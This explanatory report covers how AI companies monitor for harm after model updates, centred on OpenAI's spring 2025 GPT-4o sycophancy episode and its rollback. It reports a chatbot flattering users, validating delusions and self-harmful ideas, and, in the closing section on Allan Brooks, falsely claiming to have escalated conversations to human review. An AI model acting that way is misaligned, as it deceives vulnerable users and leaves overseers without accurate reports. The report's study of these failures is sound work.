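# How AI companies detect and escalate unexpected harms to users after a model update

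## What AI companies watch for after a model is released

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write replies. After releasing a model, the company continues to replace it with retrained or adjusted versions, called *model updates*, often under the same name. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, so a change in how the model talks reaches many of them almost at once.

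Much of the monitoring companies do after releasing an update is for misuse, such as running scams, spreading propaganda or planning violence, but the product can also harm its users. In spring 2025, updates to ChatGPT made it flatter and validate its users, and some of them lost touch with reality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

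### How an update reaches users

OpenAI published an unusually full account of its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It concerns GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT users then got by default, which had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. The steps run roughly like this:

1. Engineers give the model further training, or "post-training". They start from a base model and train it on ideal replies that people or existing models wrote. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the engineers adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate.
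2. Staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. No users take part.
3. In-house experts spend time talking to the candidate. OpenAI's staff call these trials "vibe checks", and their purpose is to catch what the automated tests miss.
4. Staff run safety evaluations, some of them *launch-blocking*, which means that a bad result can stop the release by itself. In 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.
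5. The company runs an *A/B test*, a trial that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.
6. If the results look good, everyone gets the new version. A company that regrets the decision can carry out a *rollback*, replacing the update with an earlier version.

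Apart from the expert trials, these checks cover only what somebody decided to test beforehand. This is true even of the A/B test, because although real users do unpredictable things, the company still has to choose what to compare. If it compares ratings and return visits, it learns which version people like and come back to. A harm that takes two months to develop will not show up in a shorter test, and it may not show up in a longer one if nobody measures it.

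The behaviour that got past checks in 2025 was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Researchers have not always used the word in the same way. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes later tests for other forms. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. A detector built for one form could miss another, since a model could answer every factual question correctly and keep its position under pressure but still overpraise users' half-finished ideas.

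### The signals available after release

After releasing an update, a company has five main kinds of evidence about it: ratings, usage figures, messages from users, classifier flags and the conversations themselves. Each can fail to show a harm to users in a different way.

Ratings are plentiful and record what a user thought of a reply at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings were much lower than average if it affected users' value judgements or actions, but still higher than average if it affected their grasp of reality. A falling approval rate may therefore reveal some harms, but approval can rise when users develop delusional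 beliefs.

Usage figures are also ambiguous, because people return to a product when it is useful but may also return because they can't stop using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that by April 2025 the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that very heavy use correlated with more self-reported signs of emotional dependence, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. A company therefore can't treat a rise in usage after an update as good news without checking who is using the product more, and how.

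Companies also watch for problems that people report through support requests, forms, emails to executives and social media posts. These reports can describe a problem that no one at the company has thought of, but they are noisy. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Staff opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs. Complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were also hard to interpret in 2026. Users described very different symptoms over six weeks because three unrelated product changes had each affected a different slice of traffic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude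 Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

Those were quality problems, and the people affected knew something was wrong. But a user whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a genius has no reason to complain, so a relative or doctor may have to raise the concern. Anthropic has separate internal procedures for safety concerns that come from user reports or third parties.

A *classifier* is an automated system that sorts messages or conversations into categories, such as possible self-harm. Many classifiers are language models that are given a question to answer. For example, Phang and colleagues built one that checks whether the chatbot's last message in a piece of conversation used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and answers yes, no or unsure. Classifiers can process far more text than staff could read. What happens after a classifier flags something depends on the company's purpose. According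 to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI usually responds to flagged content on ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the reply, and in rare cases bans the user.

Users' conversations hold the most detail, but companies restrict access to them for good reason. Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see what users wrote, especially if the user did not submit the conversation as feedback. The company acknowledged that these limits made its 2025 bugs harder to investigate, in a passage Willison quoted in his blog post *Anthropic*.

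### What an investigations team does

An *investigations team* looks for users who break a company's rules, for example through fraud, influence operations or planned violence. OpenAI's is called Intelligence and Investigations. The team's job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator* asks for deep expertise in at least two fields from a list that includes terrorism, fraud and child exploitation, and the ability to build data tools in SQL and Python. Another, *Abuse Investigator*, asks for at least twelve years of work on threat actors or violent offenders. Psychology and social work count towards that experience, but the job is to judge who may be dangerous to others.

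OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an example from August 2026, in which the operators of a cluster of accounts wrote prompts in Russian asking ChatGPT for social media comments, mostly in English. They told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so they connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

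The investigators traced the comments from ChatGPT to X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings. By October 2025, it had already disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

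This kind of work targets an adversary who hides and has broken a rule, and closing his account at least inconveniences him. The other remedies in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* are warnings, limits on sharing, blocked search results and deleted forum posts. Like account closure, they act on a user or a piece of content and don't change the model. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a further step, in which Anthropic's staff can add instructions to Claude in the middle of a conversation, but its example is a user who may be trying to produce spam or malware.

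### Harm to a user who has broken no rule

*Wellbeing monitoring* means looking for signs that using a product harms its users, whether or not anyone broke a rule. For example, a man might spend three weeks discussing a theory of the universe with a chatbot, sleeping less and less, while it tells him every evening that he is close to a breakthrough. He has hidden nothing and violated no policy, and if anything has gone wrong, the model's replies may be part of the cause. Closing his account might interrupt the spiral or distress him further, and other users would still be talking to the same model.

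A single message from that man would look harmless. Phang and colleagues cautioned that the bad effects of repeated use may not occur within one conversation and may not be visible from the interactions alone. They ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode over three months. For each user and classifier, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered the classifier, to see whether that share was rising or falling. Most of these lines were flat or falling, but a small group rose. Among the most affected tenth of these users, some classifiers were triggered regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

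Even so, the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the upward trends. To test the model's effect, they ran an experiment in which 981 people completed four weeks with randomly assigned versions of ChatGPT and filled in questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use. This was all research, and OpenAI had not yet made its work on emotional reliance part of its process for releasing updates.

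The remedies differ too. When Anthropic's classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, the user sees a banner with helplines and other human support, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Nobody is penalized. If Claude's replies are at fault, the people who train the model need to fix the problem.

| | Abuse investigation | Wellbeing monitoring |
|---|---|---|
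| Target of the search | Users who break a rule | Signs that the product harms its users |
| Unit examined | An account, or a network of accounts | A user over weeks, and whole groups of users before and after an update |
| Evidence | Prompts, connection data, traces on other websites | Patterns across conversations, surveys, experiments, reports from users and families |
| Remedy | Warning, ban, public exposure | Change to the model, rollback, offer of help |
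| Expertise needed | Fraud, terrorism, child protection, data analysis | Mental health, statistics, model training |

The two kinds of work overlap. A person in distress may threaten someone else, and reviewers may then have to consider a *referral*, passing the user's case to the police or another outside authority. Both also depend on *escalation*, passing a concern to someone with more authority or expertise, inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since moved closer to the approach in the right-hand column, acknowledging in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several.

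### Why a harm without a category goes unreported

A *novel harm* is one for which the company has no category, detector or responsible team yet. The usual classifiers cannot identify it because each one checks only for criteria that someone has already written. A conversation that meets none of those criteria gets the same label as a harmless one.

The systems of the time might not have flagged the conversations of the man with the theory of the universe. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, produced for 2024 under the European Union's Digital Services Act, gives harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence as examples of the categories in its moderation software. His conversations fit none of these. The first set of classifiers in the study by Phang and colleagues was closer to the subject and might have done better. It started with five broad questions, on loneliness,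 vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The system went on to narrower questions only if a relevant broad one came back positive, and otherwise recorded a no for them. A cheerful, confident man might trigger none of the five. None of the narrower questions in that set covered delusional belief, although one covered whether the chatbot had claimed to be sentient.

A human reviewer may not catch the problem either. Under the procedure OpenAI described in 2026 for possible violence, reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks a policy, suggests that the user may carry out violence, or needs a closer look. They can dismiss the rest as low risk or as no violation. A reviewer following this procedure correctly could read the man's conversations and dismiss the case.

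A company also can't measure the *prevalence* of a harm it has no category for. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given sign in a given period, and without a category there is no sign to count. The missing figure is easy to mistake for zero. Even with a category, someone has to want the count and look at it. OpenAI's moderation software had a category for self-harm in 2024, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not searching conversations for self-harm in spring 2025.

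Investigators also look for new kinds of abuse. OpenAI's job advertisements mention "novel harms" and new types of abuse, and the company wrote in its European report that it monitors for new abuse trends. But an investigator looking for a new kind of abuse still assumes that someone is abusing the product. An investigation can also begin without that assumption. Anthropic counts psychological harm among the five kinds of harm that its policy staff consider, and it has a tool that groups conversations by topic, which lets analysts see what people are doing without first deciding what counts as a violation. In 2026 Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations and used a classifier to pick out those in which people asked for personal guidance, a permitted use, to study how the model answered them.

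## The ChatGPT updates of spring 2025: which warnings came and who acted on them

In early 2025 OpenAI had no category for conversations that fed a user's delusions, but it did have warnings, the oldest about five years old. Most of the public evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI and The New York Times. OpenAI published a short post about its April update on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published the newspaper's investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

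OpenAI's posts date from the week of the events, but they are the company's account of its own mistake. The investigation came out after the serious harm to some users was widely known, and hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The two accounts agree on most of the dates but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the release.

### Replika, Bing and other early warnings

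In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. One such product was Replika, an app in which users create chatbot friends. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their chatbots. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

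Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Such a test can show that a model can give a dangerous answer, but not how often real users get one. An outside test the same year had a result at least as bad, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Medical chatbot using OpenAI’s GPT-3 told a fake patient to kill themselves* (2020).

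In memos and Slack messages, OpenAI staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while colleagues answered that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. These decisions covered one customer and one kind of content, leaving open what OpenAI should do if people became attached to a chatbot of its own.

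By 2025 OpenAI routinely tested its models' answers to questions about suicide, which had been part of Krueger's concern. But she also saw a risk in training chatbots to keep people coming back, and she told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI, however, wrote in its post of 2 May that even a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Both accounts could be true, since this use may well have grown quickly even though OpenAI's researchers had already watched Replika's users confide in a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's model.

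A second warning came in 2023, when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff then discussed how "misaligned" models, roughly those that don't behave as their makers intended, might manipulate people. In 2024 outside testers of a flirtatious new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. The voice mode prompted the company's first study of users' emotional well-being.

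Sycophancy was also a familiar risk. A researcher described "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had a rule against it in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that, under this rule, the model should act as a firm sounding board for a user's ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise". In April 2025, however, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured whether a new version followed that rule.

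### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They felt that it understood them better than any person ever had and was explaining secrets of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several of his deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this had put the new behaviour "on our radar".

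Kashmir Hill, one of the two Times reporters, was getting similar emails, which she described in the podcast episode *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (Galaxy Brain, 2025). A few came earlier, but most came from March onward. Some senders believed they had discovered that the AI was sentient, others that technology billionaires were plotting to end the world. When they asked ChatGPT what to do, it advised them to tell the media and gave them a list of journalists that included Hill.

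Around April, Hill began to phone these people and ask for their transcripts. Some had had only one strange night, such as a mother who was up breastfeeding and talked to ChatGPT for about six hours. Others still believed what it had told them, and a few got angry when she questioned it. The conversations followed a similar course, which Hill worked out by phone in a few dozen hours.

OpenAI was better placed to investigate because it held the conversations. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no finding from the lieutenants' inquiry before the next update, and neither of OpenAI's posts mentioned the emails. The emails were a good enough reason to read some transcripts with the senders' permission, even though any company with hundreds of millions of users gets strange messages and the emails alone couldn't show how common the problem was.

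On 27 March OpenAI released a GPT-4o update known internally as GG. Paying users got it first and free users over the next few weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). GG can't explain most of the March emails unless nearly all of them came from paying customers in the last five days of the month. Earlier versions were probably already producing such conversations.

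Users could have learned little about this from OpenAI's release notes. The entry for the previous GPT-4o update, on 29 January, mentions more enthusiastic use of emoji but not agreeing with users. In the entry for GG, OpenAI promises a model that "feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a series of updates, which fits the dates better than blaming any single update.

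### How HH passed its tests

For the next update, in April, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. Its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

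OpenAI described the same trial more vaguely in its May post. It said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to the post. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

These accounts are compatible if "flagged" means entered in the formal test results, since a conversation on Slack would not count. The remedy depends on how specific the testers' concern was. If they had only a vague unease, OpenAI needed better detection, such as a scored test for whatever made them uneasy. If they had named the problem and set up a Slack channel about it, detection had worked but escalation had failed. The people in charge either never heard the concern in those terms or overruled it.

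OpenAI's own description of the decision suggests that the company overruled at least some of its expert testers' concerns. It considered whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched because users in the trial had liked the model. The decision-makers therefore knew that some testers were uneasy, however the testers had described the problem. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

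Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but it is less clear who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written in July by four former US government technology officials, listed among its open questions who gave that approval and what OpenAI's internal messages showed about the risk. An investigation by 42 state attorneys general may provide some answers. In June 2026 they demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

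### From release to rollback in five days

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and the release notes described "subtle changes" in how the model responded. That Friday, someone complained on X that the model had been feeling very "yes-man like". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025).

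Over the weekend, users posted many examples on X and Reddit. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT replied that this was incredibly powerful. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included a line celebrating "the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law.

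Some of these people were joking or deliberately testing the model. VentureBeat (2025) described a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions, and others posted ridiculous business ideas to see what the model would praise. This probably made the warning more effective, because the users could see that the replies were absurd and anyone who doubted them could repeat the test in a minute. But because these users were pretending, their screenshots could not show how HH had affected people who were sincere.

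OpenAI spent those two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the flattery quickly while they prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The teams behind ChatGPT also met on Monday in an improvised war room to find out what had happened. On Tuesday Altman announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

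Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but many people then hated it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared it to New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola launched in 1985 and soon regretted. She guessed that people prefer a flattering answer when they compare two replies side by side, but that constant flattery annoys them. An A/B test can also miss harm to a minority, because a version that most people like slightly better wins even if it makes a few users lose touch with reality.

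OpenAI had automatic warnings for some other problems. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but OpenAI's monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had no comparable signal for flattery in April, so it depended on people noticing and reporting it.

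### What OpenAI said had caused it

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second described the training, in which the balance between reward signals shapes the model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

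A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training adds the two scores, after multiplying the user rating by a weight *w*:

- honest reply: 0.8 + 0.5*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

When *w* is 0.25, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.825. At 0.5 the two tie. Above 0.5 the flattering reply scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still rates the honest reply higher by the same margin as before.

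The same arithmetic shows why testing changes one at a time can mislead. The honest reply starts with a lead of 0.2. If three changes each reduce that lead by 0.08, each looks harmless alone, but together they reverse the result. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company tested the combined model before release, but not for sycophancy.

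Employees added details missing from the posts. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. This would help explain why changing the system prompt on Sunday night worked so quickly. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told users on Reddit that in using their feedback "we didn't bake in enough nuance". Georgetown Law also noted that safety staff had left and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. This may be relevant, but its brief gives no evidence that either change affected the review of HH.

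The new reward explains HH's flattery better than the wider problem, because if OpenAI introduced it in the April update, it can't explain why the March version flattered people too. But users' approval had shaped GPT-4o in other ways. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' choices. In its first post, OpenAI also described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a general practice. HH may have taken an existing tendency to flatter further than users would tolerate.

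### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this, as does the Journal, and it fits OpenAI's release notes, which list no other new version of GPT-4o between 27 March and 25 April. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with HH.

But on Sunday 27 April Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which were HH and GG, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. Reverting GG too might not have solved the problem, since the strange emails had begun before most people had it.

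Hill said on the podcast that OpenAI knew by then that the earlier version was too sycophantic, but that she didn't think it had realized how bad the effects on users were. Altman's word "annoying" supports her view, since it suggests he saw flattery as a matter of bad manners. By 2 May, though, OpenAI had written that behaviour like HH's could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. At the time, hundreds of millions of people were using a version that Altman had just called too sycophantic. The company had announced that it was building tests for sycophancy, but neither post included measurements comparing GG with HH.

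In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), published on 8 May, Adler, who had also led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities before leaving, asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Longreads (2025) noted that in the same month Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent three weeks convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. OpenAI had withdrawn HH in April, but the Journal judged that GPT-4o "remained sycophantic" after the rollback, and it stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

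| Warning | Who held it | What it could show | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress of Replika users and Krueger's tests, from 2020 | Safety and policy researchers | People came to depend on chatbots, and the model could give dangerous advice | Parted ways with Replika and barred developers from adult content |
| Bing's threats and declarations of love, 2023 | The public and OpenAI's staff | A model could behave very differently in a long conversation | Discussed manipulation internally |
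| Emails to company leaders, March 2025 | Altman, then his lieutenants | Some users believed that ChatGPT had revealed great truths to them | Altman asked for an inquiry, with no reported change to the model |
| Unease about HH, April 2025 | Model Behavior | People who knew the model well found it too flattering | Released HH |
| Complaints about HH, 25 to 27 April | Users on X and Reddit, and Altman | HH praised absurd and dangerous ideas | Changed the system prompt and rolled HH back |
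| Altman's remark about "the last couple" of updates, 27 April | Altman | GG was too sycophantic as well | Restored GG and kept it |

The public complaints were the only warning that led the company to withdraw a model. They were embarrassing, easy to verify and all about a version that had just come out. Withdrawing HH also caused little disruption, because nobody had relied on it for more than a few days. Withdrawing GG would have meant losing a month-old improvement in coding to prevent a harm that no one had measured. The people in the most trouble had written to praise ChatGPT rather than complain.

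### Nearly fifty crises

By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the total because they show step by step how the chatbot encouraged a belief. Hill and a colleague obtained a transcript of about 3,000 pages from Brooks and showed parts of it to the mathematician Terence Tao, who confirmed that the formula sounded impressive but was nonsense.

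The total doesn't measure how common such crises are, because it includes only cases that came to the newspaper's attention. Many of Hill's first cases reached her because ChatGPT had told people to write to her. The true number is probably higher, since the total leaves out users who became delusional and told nobody.

The total alone also can't show that ChatGPT caused the crises. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one person in 10,000 had a mental health crisis each month for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, about 50,000 of its users would have one every month, and some of them would be chatting with it at the time. To show that the chatbot raised the risk, someone would have to compare similar people who used it differently or used different versions.

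The cases are equally hard to assign to an update. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT at times suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His conversations began before OpenAI released the HH version, so an investigation of that version alone would have missed much of what happened to him.

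Other counts differ widely. Fortune (2025) cited researchers who knew of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, according to the Journal. The group said most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would probably account for many cases even if it were no more dangerous than rival models.

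The counts also leave out people the model helped. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025.

People also disagree about who was at risk. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Some of the people in Hill's cases had jobs, families and no previous diagnosis. Interviews can't rule out a vulnerability that no doctor had noticed, but a company that looked only for users with a known psychiatric history would have missed these people.

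Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court had yet found those allegations to be true.

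## Collecting and sorting reports from users, staff and outsiders

A company has no detector for a new kind of harm, so its first evidence is usually somebody's description of what happened. People send these descriptions wherever they can. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which reprinted her complaint.

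Each channel gives a company a different selection of cases:

| Channel | What it catches | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Support messages | Detailed accounts from users whose conversations the company can find | Users who think nothing is wrong, and problems that fit no standard topic |
| Emails to executives | Strange cases that people don't think of as support requests | Most users never write to an executive, and nobody may follow up |
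| Staff concerns | Problems before release, from people who know the model well | Effects that take weeks of use, and concerns that colleagues treat as a matter of taste |
| Social media | Sudden changes that many users notice within hours | Private distress, with jokes and imitations mixed in |
| Journalists | Whole stories, with transcripts and interviews | Undramatic cases, and each story prompts more reports |
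| Clinicians | People ill enough to need treatment | Milder cases, and often the model version |
| Regulators' complaint files | People who could not get help from the company | Unverified claims that may take months to come out |
| Incident databases | Public cases from many companies | Harms that newspapers did not cover |

Clinicians can diagnose psychosis, which support agents can't. Zafar reported in *AI Psychosis* that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had seen a dozen patients admitted to hospital with psychosis linked to AI use. He thought AI had played a key role in distorting their thinking but had not directly caused the illness. A company can't calculate a rate from his count, and it would also need to know which models the patients had used. Clinicians and relatives can send such observations to the AI Psychological Research Coalition,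 which makes them available to researchers, according to University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*.

Lawsuits usually come much later. In November 2025, more than six months after OpenAI withdrew HH, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

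### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about pi, and the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, according to Michigan Public (2026). It ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. ChatGPT told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security holes he had supposedly found. After about three weeks, he stopped believing these claims with the help of Google's Gemini chatbot.

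Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long extracts from it, which show that Brooks tried to report the problem twice, first through ChatGPT and then to OpenAI's support team.

Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, and it replied that it would escalate the matter internally "right now". When he asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said his distressed language automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

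ChatGPT had made all of this up. Landymore explained in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that it cannot start a human review or tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that OpenAI confirmed it had not.

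A model's false claim that it has alerted staff is dangerous because a user who believes it may not report the problem anywhere else. In early April 2025, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT to compile and save many hours of writing. ChatGPT said it had escalated the issue to human support, was contacting them every hour, and the user could rest because help was coming. The user waited, with dangerously high blood pressure, and later complained to the FTC. A company could find some of these reports by searching for conversations in which its model claims to have alerted staff.

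Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He said he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" that had severely affected him psychologically, and that he feared others might come to harm before they escaped. He described how ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and he offered the full transcripts.

After Brooks exchanged some messages with an automated screener, OpenAI sent a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He wrote that this was a serious report of psychological harm and requested immediate escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI then sent a general message about chatbots' factual errors and encouraged him to give ChatGPT's bad replies a thumbs-down.

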